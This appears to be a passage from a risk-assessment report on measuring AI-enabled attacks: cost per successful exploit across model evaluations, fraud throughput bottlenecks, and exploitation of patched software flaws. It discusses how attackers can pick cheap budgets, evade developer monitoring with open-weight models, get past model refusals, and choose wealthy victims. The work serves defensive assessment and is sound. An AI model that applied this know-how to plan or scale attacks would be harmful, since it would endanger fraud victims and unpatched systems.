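The exploitation results show that models can rank differently by cost than by success rate. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, completing 27 of 40 exploits for $63, or $2.33 each. The same type of agent using GPT-4.1 completed 22 for $5, or 23 cents each. An assessment of peak capability would rate the Claude agent as more dangerous, but for an attacker with many similar targets, the GPT-4.1 agent cost about a tenth as much per successful exploit.

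The rewards measure what companies pay for help with security, which can differ greatly from what a criminal would earn or a victim would lose. Zhang and colleagues did not put a value on the exploits because the harm is harder to quantify. Their dollar totals therefore reflect the agents' worth to defenders much better than the danger from attackers. The models are also old, so the costs are useful mainly for comparing methods of assessment.

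In a more recent study, *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) set a spending limit from the start. They gave each model three attempts at each of 39 challenges from hacking competitions, for a total of 117 attempts. They stopped any attempt that exceeded its limit, usually $2.10, and counted it as a failure. The table gives some of their results, with a corrected cost per success in the last column.

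| Model | Cap per attempt | Success rate | Total cost | Published cost per solve | Total cost ÷ all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $42.47 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $48.88 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | $40.66 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $94.58 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
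| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | $1.55 | $0.42 | $0.14 |

The published figures appear to be three times too high as costs per success, because they divide the cost of all 117 attempts by the average number of challenges solved in one pass through the 39. The total cost must cover all three passes, since Claude Opus 4.8's $94.58 would average $2.43 per attempt over only 39 attempts, more than the cap allowed. The correction doesn't change the models' ranking, but an assessor who used the published figures would overestimate what an attacker pays per success.

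Refusals distort the costs too. GPT-5.6 Sol appears cheapest in the table because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts, at almost no cost, and the few challenges it did attempt were evidently cheap to solve. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, it solved 87.2%, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may also have changed between the runs. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt, so its score of zero reflects its safeguards, not its ability. Assessors need to separate the two, because an attacker who gets past the refusals will pay what the model costs to run when it attempts the task.

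### Where to cap a run

A low cap on each run's budget can stop runs that were about to succeed, but a high cap can waste money on runs that never will. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, measured the effect of the cap by giving models unusually large budgets. Budgets are usually set in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and developers charge for. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, the average run cost about $10 and every run cost less than $60.

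On difficult challenges, the cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, because a very small budget produced almost no successes. At larger budgets it rose, because the extra steps prolonged runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake. AISI recommends calculating the cost at several budgets and looking for the lowest one.

The token cap with the best success rate can be well above the one with the lowest cost per success. AISI uses the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its whole budget, an attacker would use 40 million tokens per success with the small cap and 167 million with the large one. Successful runs stop early, so the true difference would be smaller, but an attacker with many targets might still prefer the small cap.

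The two DeepSeek rows in the table show the same trade-off. Kassianik and colleagues replayed the $2.10 run as if they had capped each attempt at 80 cents. The higher cap added 12 successes and cost $18.45 more, or about $1.54 per extra success, compared with 34 cents per success under the lower cap. A test of peak capability should therefore use the high cap, and a test of cheap attacks should report the cap with the lowest cost per success. If no attacker in the threat model could afford that cap, the assessor should use a cap they could afford.

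Extra spending improved results much less in Kassianik and colleagues' test of defenders' work, in which models used security logs to investigate two past break-ins. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. This is a weak reason not to assume that cheaper AI helps attackers and defenders equally, because the test has 31 questions from an old public dataset and some models could earn half the points without access to the logs.

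### What to include in the cost

Irregular suggests reporting the cost of a successful attack in both dollars and tokens. The dollar figure shows what an attacker would pay now, and the token count lets a later assessor recalculate the cost at new prices. Token counts alone are a poor way to compare models, since a token from a small model can cost far less than one from a large model.

The relevant price is usually that of the cheapest model that can carry out the attack, which may not be the model under review. If an older model can already do it for $50, a new one that does it for $60 adds little to the risk from that attack. Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves, as TrustedSec did in its tests, pay for hardware and electricity instead of a developer's price per token.

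Labour, infrastructure and tool-building are harder to include. If each attempt needs *h* in human labour, and the attacker spends *F* on preparation that serves *S* successes, the full cost is:

cost per success = (*c* + *h*) ÷ *p* + *F* ÷ *S*

Even a little labour per attempt can cost more than using the model. Five minutes of checking at $30 an hour costs $2.50, which at a 1.7% success rate adds $147 to the cost of each success. Preparation costs matter less as the number of successful attacks grows. Spending $20,000 on tools adds $2,000 per success if there are ten successes, but only $2 if there are 10,000.

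Published figures mostly leave these costs out. In their hacking test, Kassianik and colleagues counted only model use and treated running commands as free. BountyBench's figures also cover only model use. Hacking challenges take less labour than real attacks, because a hidden piece of text confirms each success, whereas a real attacker may have to check many false leads. Irregular points out that novices who can't reproduce the evaluators' setup will pay more than the measured cost, while skilled attackers with their own tools may pay less.

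### Costs in system cards

Developers report these costs inconsistently in their system cards. The cards generally give only success rates, but Irregular named two exceptions, the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The table adds three later OpenAI cards.

| System card | What it reports about cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Average cost per attempt and per successful attempt, on one test |
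| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Average cost per success of $3.70 to $12.90, depending on the type of challenge |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | No cost per success in Irregular's results |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Lower cost per success than GPT-5.4, by a factor of 2.7 on long attack scenarios |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About one-third of GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success, at equal token prices |

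The GPT-5.2 card is the most useful of the OpenAI cards because it gives amounts in dollars. OpenAI reports average costs of $10.80 for finding and exploiting flaws, $3.70 for simulated network attacks and $12.90 for avoiding detection. These averages cover only the challenges the model solved and assume GPT-5's prices. An assessor would also need to know how much Irregular, which ran the tests, spent on the unsolved ones.

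For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI gave only the success rates from Irregular's tests. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it included cost again, but as a ratio, with cost per success falling 2.7-fold from GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts at Irregular's long attack scenarios, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. This 2.9-fold rise in the success rate is close to the fall in cost per success, which suggests that the saving came mainly from fewer failures, not cheaper runs.

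The comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) holds the price per token constant. This isolates the gain from using fewer tokens and succeeding more often, but attackers pay the actual price. If Astra's tokens cost three times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, the cost per success would be the same for both models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes successful runs as substantially less expensive, but if that comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs, it doesn't measure the cost per success. Without dollar amounts, an assessor can't tell whether the cost of an attack has fallen from $9,000 to $3,000 or from $9 to $3.

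Like Meta's pass@10 score, OpenAI's own tests in simulated networks don't show the cost per success. In the GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so the cost per success can be up to 16 times higher for one pass than for another.

All the costs in these cards are for hacking. The cards give no cost per success for phishing, consumer fraud, harassment or hoax threats, where the same calculation would be at least as useful.

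### Live defences and falling prices

In most of these tests, nobody tries to stop the attack. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.2 card that its simulated networks lack the monitoring and defences that could disrupt a real intrusion, and have fewer distractions than a network in daily use. AISI makes a similar point about GPT-5.5, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. In a real network, defenders would probably block some of the successful runs and make others longer, so both *p* and *c* could change.

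A less convenient setting can raise the cost of an attack even without defenders. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that models solved nine of ten web challenges, but the cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 when they had to search a wide area and choose their own targets. The study ran in the second half of 2025 with models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*, so the increase may be smaller for newer models.

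Tests have since become harder. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help, although AISI had planted no route in. This weakens the argument that models succeed only because evaluators leave weaknesses for them to find. Models are still relatively weak at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at the simulated network attacks but in only 52% of evasion attempts, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The cost of attacking a well-monitored network may therefore have fallen more slowly than the costs measured in tests without defenders.

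Falling prices bias the figures in the opposite direction. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year. Evaluators therefore need to report the date, model name and token price with each cost per success, and repeat the test as prices change. This is most important for open-weight models, because a developer that releases one on the grounds that an attack costs too much to be worthwhile can't withdraw it when cheaper computing makes such attacks worthwhile.

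## Measuring how many attacks one operator can run

A low cost per success leads to many attacks only if criminals can carry them out in large numbers. An operator may be one person or a gang, and assessors should measure its throughput by counting only the attacks that achieve their aim. In the first invented fraud, each operator made 200,000 attempts a year, but only 1% of them took any money, which is 2,000 a year, or five to six a day.

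### Finding the stage that limits an attack

To measure throughput, an assessor divides the attack into stages and works out how much each stage can handle per day. The stages of a fraud might be finding people, talking to them, receiving their payments and moving the money out of reach. The assessor then converts each capacity into completed attacks, by multiplying it by the share of cases that go on to succeed. The smallest result is the throughput of the whole attack:

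completed attacks per day = smallest value of (stage capacity per day × share that go on to succeed)

In another hypothetical fraud, a gang's staff handle 500 conversations a day, and 2% of the people they talk to agree to pay. The accounts that receive the money can take 60 payments a day. The gang then automates the conversations.

| | With staff | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 500 | 50,000 |
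| People who agree to pay (2%) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Payments the accounts can take | 60 | 60 |
| Completed frauds a day | 10 | 60 |

Automation lets the gang hold a hundred times as many conversations, but the number of frauds rises only sixfold because the accounts can take payments from only 3,000 of the 50,000 conversations a day. The number of accounts is now the limit, so doubling it would double the number of frauds, whereas extra accounts would have made no difference before automation.

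Losses could still grow more than sixfold, because a gang that has 1,000 willing victims but can handle only 60 payments can choose the richest. If those 60 people pay three times the average, losses rise 18-fold. Criminals already select victims this way. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, which build an online relationship with someone before steering them into a fake investment. Workers asked early on about people's jobs and investment experience, and dropped those who had little money or seemed sceptical.

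### Human minutes per completed attack

The companion measure is human minutes per completed attack, which is all the time people spend on the operation, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. It indicates how many attacks a given workforce could complete if human time were the only limit.

Suppose each conversation in the invented fraud takes staff 10 minutes and each payment takes another 20. Before automation, the gang spends 5,200 minutes a day on 500 conversations and 10 payments, or 520 minutes per fraud. After automation, it runs 3,000 conversations a day, the most its accounts allow, and completes 60 frauds. If one conversation in 20 gets stuck and needs 10 minutes of help, staff spend 1,500 minutes helping and 1,200 on payments. That is 45 minutes per fraud, so one person working eight hours could complete about 11 a day.

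The rescues also limit how many conversations the gang can run in the automated stage. At the same rate, 50,000 conversations would need 25,000 minutes of help a day, about five times the staff time the gang used before automation. Even if the software could hold that many conversations, the gang would have to hire more people or make the system more reliable to run them all.

Robotics researchers have a similar measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot stays active without attention and how long each interaction takes. In its simplest form:

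fan-out = average time between interactions ÷ average length of an interaction

A scam conversation that needs two minutes of attention every hour has a fan-out of 30, meaning one operator could run 30 at once. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a system for supervising drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. About half the interactions took five seconds and the rest took roughly 40 to 50. Together, these figures imply a fan-out of nine to twelve. Real operators may manage fewer, since several drones or conversations can need help at the same moment.

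### Where AI lowers cost along the attack chain

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated the human-days that each stage of an attack takes, to find the bottlenecks. They argue that the main risk from advanced AI in cybersecurity is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for stages that used to require a lot of it. They propose tracking this the way statisticians track inflation, by choosing a "basket" of typical attacks and regularly estimating how much AI changes what each stage requires.

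Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the time and money needed to repeat 13 major historical attacks without AI. The team called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources. Weaponization, or preparing malicious code and other tools, was a bottleneck in nine attacks and averaged 36% of the resources. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, was a bottleneck in seven attacks and averaged 19%.

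These shares are a good guide to the cost of one attack but a poor guide to how many attacks an operator can run. If AI made weaponization free, a budget split in the average way would pay for only about 1.6 times as many attacks. Attackers can also reuse a tool on thousands of targets, so the most expensive stage of a single attack may hardly limit a mass campaign. Receiving payments may take very little labour and still limit how many attacks an operator can complete in a day. The team also chose its 13 cases for their exceptional impact, and they include Stuxnet, the sabotage software discovered in 2010. An assessor of consumer fraud could use the same method but would need a set of ordinary scams.

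### Limits that parallelism removes

An operator who relies on human workers is limited by how many conversations each worker can hold, which languages they know and how long their shifts last. Running many copies of a model at once removes these limits, because the software can answer thousands of people in dozens of languages through the night.

These limits matter a great deal in romance baiting. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, managed the operation or ran its technology. All 34 insiders the team interviewed about AI from late 2024 into 2025 reported daily use of ChatGPT, including for translation. Tests in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once were much less common. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle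 to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than using models. Model prices have since fallen, so that comparison may no longer hold.

If AI did all the chatting and the remaining work grew in proportion to the number of victims, the same total workforce could complete at most 1 ÷ 0.13, or about 7.7, times as many frauds. To reach that limit, the division would have to retrain its chat workers for the remaining jobs, which would be difficult because gangs give the final stage, when victims hand over large sums, only to their most skilled people. If those specialists are already fully occupied, automating the chat would not at first increase the number of completed frauds.

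Payment records suggest that scams with AI tools handle more victims. According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis found that operations linked to sellers of AI tools generated 35.1 transfers a day and took in an average of $3.2 million, compared with 3.89 transfers and $719,000 for others. Investment Executive explains that Chainalysis identified the first group by finding known scammers whose blockchain payments went to sellers of AI tools. The ninefold difference in transfers is therefore weak evidence that the tools let scammers handle more victims, since large operations may be more likely to buy them. Counting transfers also overstates the number of victims when one person pays several times.

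### Limits that remain

A gang that runs more copies of a model does not get more bank accounts, phone numbers or social media profiles, so the copies have to share the ones it has. Online services also limit how many messages each account can send. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents needed to set up a profile. If a platform closed each profile after it had contacted 100 people, the documents alone would cost 70 cents to $1 per contact, more than the 50 cents for a whole attempt in the first invented fraud.

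Getting the money out is often harder still, as it was for spammers. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley argued that the bottleneck in online bank fraud was recruiting money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often without knowing its source. They pointed out that stolen bank logins sold for only about 5% of the money in the accounts, which suggested that buyers had trouble withdrawing it. This evidence is indirect, and they had earlier suggested that prices were low because criminals in these markets cheated one another. Many scam victims now send the money themselves, sometimes in cryptocurrency, so recruiting mules may no longer be the bottleneck.

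Florêncio and Herley also noted that sending too much money through a mule too quickly makes the account's purpose obvious to the bank. Higher volume can therefore reduce the number of payments that mule accounts can take. Suppose the 60 payments a day in the invented fraud come from opening 12 new accounts a day, each of which takes five payments before the bank closes it. If the extra traffic helps banks spot the accounts after three payments, capacity falls to 36 payments a day, and automation has raised the number of frauds 3.6-fold instead of sixfold.

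Scammers with a fixed number of accounts for receiving money may gain nothing by working faster. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, simulated scammers whose contacts included both real victims and AI agents posing as victims. The agents tried to learn the scammers' account details so that banks could shut the accounts down. The scammers had 50 accounts and could not replace them. At 1,000 contacts a day the accounts lasted 0.68 days, and at 8,000 a day they lasted 0.08. The scammers held almost the same number of total conversations and earned almost the same from each, so contacting eight times as many people a day brought in no more money.

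Wider reach was the exception. When the same number of AI agents had to cover eight times as many contacts, the scammers held 3,934 conversations instead of 1,077 and earned nearly twice as much from each, so their total earnings rose about sevenfold.

Both results assume that scammers cannot replace accounts, but real gangs can buy more capacity. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites Chainalysis's estimate that Chinese-language laundering networks had nearly 1,800 active wallets in 2025, up from a handful a few years earlier, and handled $16.1 billion that year. An assessor who treats the limit of 60 payments a day as permanent will underestimate the harm. A better assessment would estimate how quickly the gang could add accounts and at what price, and include that price in the cost per success.

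### The hardware that campaigns need

Computing power is unlikely to be the main limit on text-based campaigns. In *Small models, big threats* (January 2026), Puri estimated the hardware needed for four campaigns based on past cases: phishing a company's employees, running a political botnet, cloning voices for fraud and generating fake nude images. All four used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on low-cost hardware. Puri measured the computing power needed to generate each kind of text, image or audio, then simulated campaigns of different sizes.

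Most of the simulated campaigns could run on a single chip, either Nvidia's V100 (an old data-centre model) or Apple's M2 Ultra (sold in desktop computers). Ten V100s, which would cost thousands of dollars second-hand, provided more computing power than even the highest estimates, which Puri had raised tenfold to allow for work the simulation left out. Phishing needs so little because the text is generated slowly. The largest simulated campaign sent 25,000 emails of up to 500 tokens each over at least 15 days, or fewer than 10 tokens a second.

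The voice-cloning estimate covers a single live conversation, in which the system must reply within one or two seconds. A gang making 1,000 calls at once would need far more hardware, so the ten-chip result does not apply to mass calling.

Puri estimated how much content the hardware could produce, not how many attacks would succeed. The phishing simulation assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts, which may be the hardest part. Puri also acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns. Still, the low hardware needs matter because an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately avoids the developer's rate limits. Banks, phone companies and online platforms control most of the remaining limits.

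### Testing throughput with simulated targets

Evaluators can test throughput safely in an environment isolated from real people, with simulated targets and dummy payment accounts. They give an operator a fixed amount of working time, once with the model and once with only the tools attackers already have. They then increase the number of targets from 10 to 100 to 1,000 and record how many cases get through each stage. If the number of conversations keeps rising but the number of completed attacks does not, a stage after the conversation is limiting throughput.

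The simulation needs realistic obstacles, such as message caps and accounts that close after a few payments. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly recommend including incomplete information and active defences. The test also has to last long enough for supplies to run out. In Satyam and colleagues' model, a one-hour test would have recorded most of the eightfold gain in speed but missed that the accounts would be used up within two hours.

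Researchers can use simulated victims to measure how many conversations a system can handle, but simulated victims can be much easier or harder to deceive than real people. Researchers should therefore estimate the share of victims who pay from studies with human volunteers and a harmless substitute for payment. Gressel and colleagues, for example, ended a week of conversations by asking volunteers to install a harmless app.

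A common mistake is to count messages instead of completed attacks. If each conversation in the invented fraud takes 40 messages, automation raises the daily total from 20,000 messages to 2 million, but completed frauds rise only from 10 to 60. Extrapolating from the speed of one stage of an attack causes a similar error. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a hacking system that took 200 to 400 seconds to gain access to a machine and succeeded 60% of the time. One copy running all day would break into 130 to 260 machines only if it had an endless supply of equally vulnerable ones, and gaining access may be only the first step towards stealing anything.

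Evaluators can also overstate throughput by not counting the time people spend rescuing stuck runs, for example by restarting a crashed program, passing an identity check or correcting a mistake. In the invented fraud, leaving out this time would cut the measured labour from 45 minutes per fraud to 20 and make one person appear able to complete 24 frauds a day instead of 11. Because real operations differ in how much they automate, evaluators should log the length and purpose of every intervention and report separately how many attacks the system completed without help.

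## Assessing the exploitation of known software flaws in volume

When a software maker publishes a fix for a security flaw, attackers can compare the old code with the new, see what changed and write an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to break in. The potential victims are the systems that still lack the fix when the exploit is ready. Defenders often used to have weeks to install a fix. The WannaCry malware, for example, struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released its fix, according to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic.

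AI can increase the harm from known flaws without finding new ones. If it speeds up exploit-writing, attacks begin while more systems are unpatched. Attackers can also exploit more of the published flaws if AI makes exploits cheaper.

The effect of speed depends on how fast owners patch. Suppose 100,000 systems have a flaw, and every *m* days half of those still unpatched receive the fix. After *t* days:

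unpatched systems = 100,000 × 0.5^(*t* ÷ *m*)

| Median time to patch | Unpatched if the exploit is ready on day 30 | Unpatched if it is ready on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5,100 | 90,600 |
| 87 days | 78,700 | 99,200 |

An attacker with the earlier exploit can hit almost 18 times as many targets when owners patch quickly, but only about a quarter more when they patch slowly, because most of the slowly patched systems would still have been open to a slow attacker. For slow patchers, the larger danger is that attackers can exploit more flaws. Real patching is less regular than this, since automatic updates go out in batches and some devices never get them, so an assessor should use the actual patching record where one exists.

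### Time to exploit and time to patch

Attackers already move fast on the flaws they choose. In the third quarter of 2026, the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between the disclosure of a serious flaw and its exploitation, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). *M-Trends 2026* (Google Cloud, 2026) reports a mean time to exploit of about minus seven days, meaning that attacks began a week before the fix on average. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, about 29% of which were exploited on or before the day of publication.

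The negative times come from attacks on flaws that had no fix yet. Faster patching can't prevent those attacks, so an assessor of known flaws should leave the negative times out of the average.

These averages also cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024 but only 0.8% of those disclosed. If attackers already need just three days to exploit the flaws they prefer, AI can't save them much time. It has far more room to increase the share of flaws they exploit.

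Patching takes much longer. In data from February 2026, the credit rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for the rest (Poireault, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, 2026). The 107-day figure deserves more attention than it usually gets, because cheaper exploit-writing would lead attackers to use more of these other flaws, which organizations are slowest to patch.

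A general median patching time can be badly wrong for a particular product. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically offers a Windows fix to 90% of a fleet's devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues. Android phones wait far longer for fixes to Linux, on which Android is built. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) found a median delay of 181 days across eight cases in which a fix reached Google's Pixel phones. Medians also differ between surveys. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which the median had risen from 32 days, well below the 87 that Moody's found.

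### The share of flaws a model can exploit, and the price

The early evidence came from Fang and colleagues in 2024. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that their GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a small set of published flaws, while GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. The commonly cited cost is about $8.80 per flaw, but both this figure and the 87% success rate are now out of date.

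A year later, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presented CVE-Genie, a system in which several AI agents rebuild the vulnerable software, write an exploit and check that it works. It reproduced 428 of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, or 51%. More than half of the 428 had no public exploit to copy. In early tests, CVE-Genie's successful attempts took about 18 minutes on average, while human experts in an earlier project took more than 3,600 hours to reproduce 368 flaws, or almost ten hours each.

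The reported cost is $2.77 per flaw, but it is unclear whether that means per flaw attempted or per flaw reproduced. If it means per attempt, each success cost about $5.44. If it covers only the successes, the cost of the failures has to be added, and in the early tests failures cost up to twice as much as successes.

The CVE-Genie team chose flaws in software with public source code. CVE-Genie reproduced 73% of the flaws in software libraries, 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found a similar pattern. Agents reproduced flaws in simple libraries but consistently failed on services that needed several components and a login. Those services are closer than simple libraries to what a criminal would attack.

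Reproducing a flaw can also fall far short of a break-in. One of CVE-Genie's successes made a text-processing library crash, which might interrupt a service but would not let anyone steal from it. *PoCEvolve* (2026), the cheapest result from that year, produced proof-of-concept exploits for 85.3% of the flaws tested at about 12 cents and 45 minutes each. These exploits demonstrate a flaw but do not necessarily allow a break-in.

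Three other studies from 2026 set harder goals:

- Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, 21 fixes for the core of Windows. It had to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine.
- Shehada and Qian used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to attack Android from an ordinary app. They first tested the exploits on virtual devices, then adapted nine of them to real Pixel phones, where 12 of 14 trials succeeded.
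- Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, gave agents the compiled programs before and after a fix, without source code. The agents had to steal a secret from a running copy of the vulnerable program.

The table divides the total cost by the number of successes, as before, so it includes failures.

| Study | Flaws attempted | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoCEvolve* | Not comparable | 85.3%, demonstration only | $0.14 |
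| Ullah and colleagues | 841 | 428, demonstration only | $5.44, if $2.77 is per attempt |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 | 100 | 20 | $141 |
| Shehada and Qian | 152 | 17 | $1,692 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | 21 | 8 | About $1,960 |

The price depends far more on what counts as success than on the year of the study. An assessor who took 14 cents as the price of a break-in would be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

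The success rate in the Android study also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Shehada and Qian started with 10,301 published Linux flaws, of which 152 passed their checks for relevance to Android. Their agent triggered 38 of these from an ordinary app and turned 17 into full exploits. That is 45% of the flaws it triggered, 11% of the relevant flaws and 0.2% of the original set. Most of the original set didn't affect Android in a useful way, so 0.2% would badly understate the model's skill, but it is the right figure for predicting how many Android exploits a year's worth of Linux flaws might produce. The success rate could rise with more spending, since 16 of the 21 failed runs ended when they reached the $1,250 limit.

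The $1,692 cost of an Android exploit works out to $1.69 per phone if the exploit is used on 1,000 phones. Updating an exploit for a newer version of the same Android system cost a median of $11.59. Low costs matter most for flaws that affect few systems, so less popular software may become worth attacking.

Cheaper models may lower the price further. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a researcher used GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn a published fix for Chrome into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40. That price covers one successful session, so it is weak evidence of the cost per success.

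Exploiting known flaws in volume does not require a model at OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns unknown flaws and well-defended targets. When OpenAI said on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out that level for Astra, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the Android exploits, was rated only High, so a rating below Critical is not evidence that a model adds little harm through known flaws.

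### Counting exposed systems

The number of unpatched systems is often the weakest figure in an assessment. Researchers can scan the internet for vulnerable versions of a program, as they did after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software. Almost two months later, 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable, according to a study that Wijayadi and colleagues cite. Researchers can't scan phones or machines inside company networks this way, so an assessor may have to work from software versions. Shehada and Qian found that 64.1% of the Pixel system releases they examined contained at least one of the 17 exploited flaws they studied when that flaw was already public. To estimate how many phones were vulnerable, an assessor would also need to know how many ran each release.

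An unpatched system is not always one that an attacker can reach or break into, so the count needs two more factors:

expected break-ins = unpatched systems × share attackers can reach × success rate

In the invented example with a seven-day median, if attackers can reach 40% of the systems and succeed against half of those, an exploit used everywhere on day 1 would break into about 18,100 systems, compared with about 1,000 on day 30.

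The share that attackers can reach depends on what the exploit needs. The Windows exploits require a foothold on the machine, and the Android ones require the victim to install a malicious app. Both are poorly suited to attacking millions of strangers unless the criminal has a cheap way to meet these requirements. Flaws that need neither a login nor action by the victim suit mass attacks much better. Pogorelec reports that 34 of the 43 serious flaws newly exploited in the third quarter were of this kind.

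The success rate depends partly on protections other than the fix. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, adding standard defences against memory attacks, and only two exploits then succeeded. If the other 80 programs had also withstood attack and each attempt had cost the same, the cost per success would have risen from $141 to about $1,400. The team cautions that chance and technical failures explain part of the drop. Even so, an assessor should check whether a test used the protections that real systems have.

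### The price of a long attack

Breaking in through a known flaw may be only the first step of an attack. To estimate the cost of the later steps, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used The Last Ones, the same simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it gave GPT-5.5. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the cost of a 100-million-token run.

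| Model | Type | Cost of a run | Finished the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Closed | About $85 | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | About $46 (estimate) | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open-weight | $1.19 | No |

These are prices for incomplete attacks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model. With no successes in ten runs, the success rate could still be as high as 26%, so a completed attack would have cost at least $330 with either Opus model, $180 with GLM-5.2 and $5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek figure is low only because ten failures at $1.19 each are weak evidence, and it is not an estimate of what the model could do.

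Prices for the Institute's shorter tasks are a better basis for comparison, because they cover only tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at 28 cents. An attacker could therefore save a lot of money, and avoid the developer's monitoring, by using an open-weight model for work it can do reliably. The Institute used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ.

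Open-weight models have since finished the whole attack. Kimi K3 did so in one of ten attempts later that month, according to Crosley, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The simulation starts after the attacker has gained access and includes no defenders, so even the cost of a completed run would not be the cost of robbing a well-guarded company.

### Whether defenders gain as much

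Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and a flaw they fix everywhere before attackers know of it does no harm. Crosley reports that, according to Anthropic, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models became public. Fixes can also be cheap to write, and the BountyBench agents wrote them for 58 cents each.

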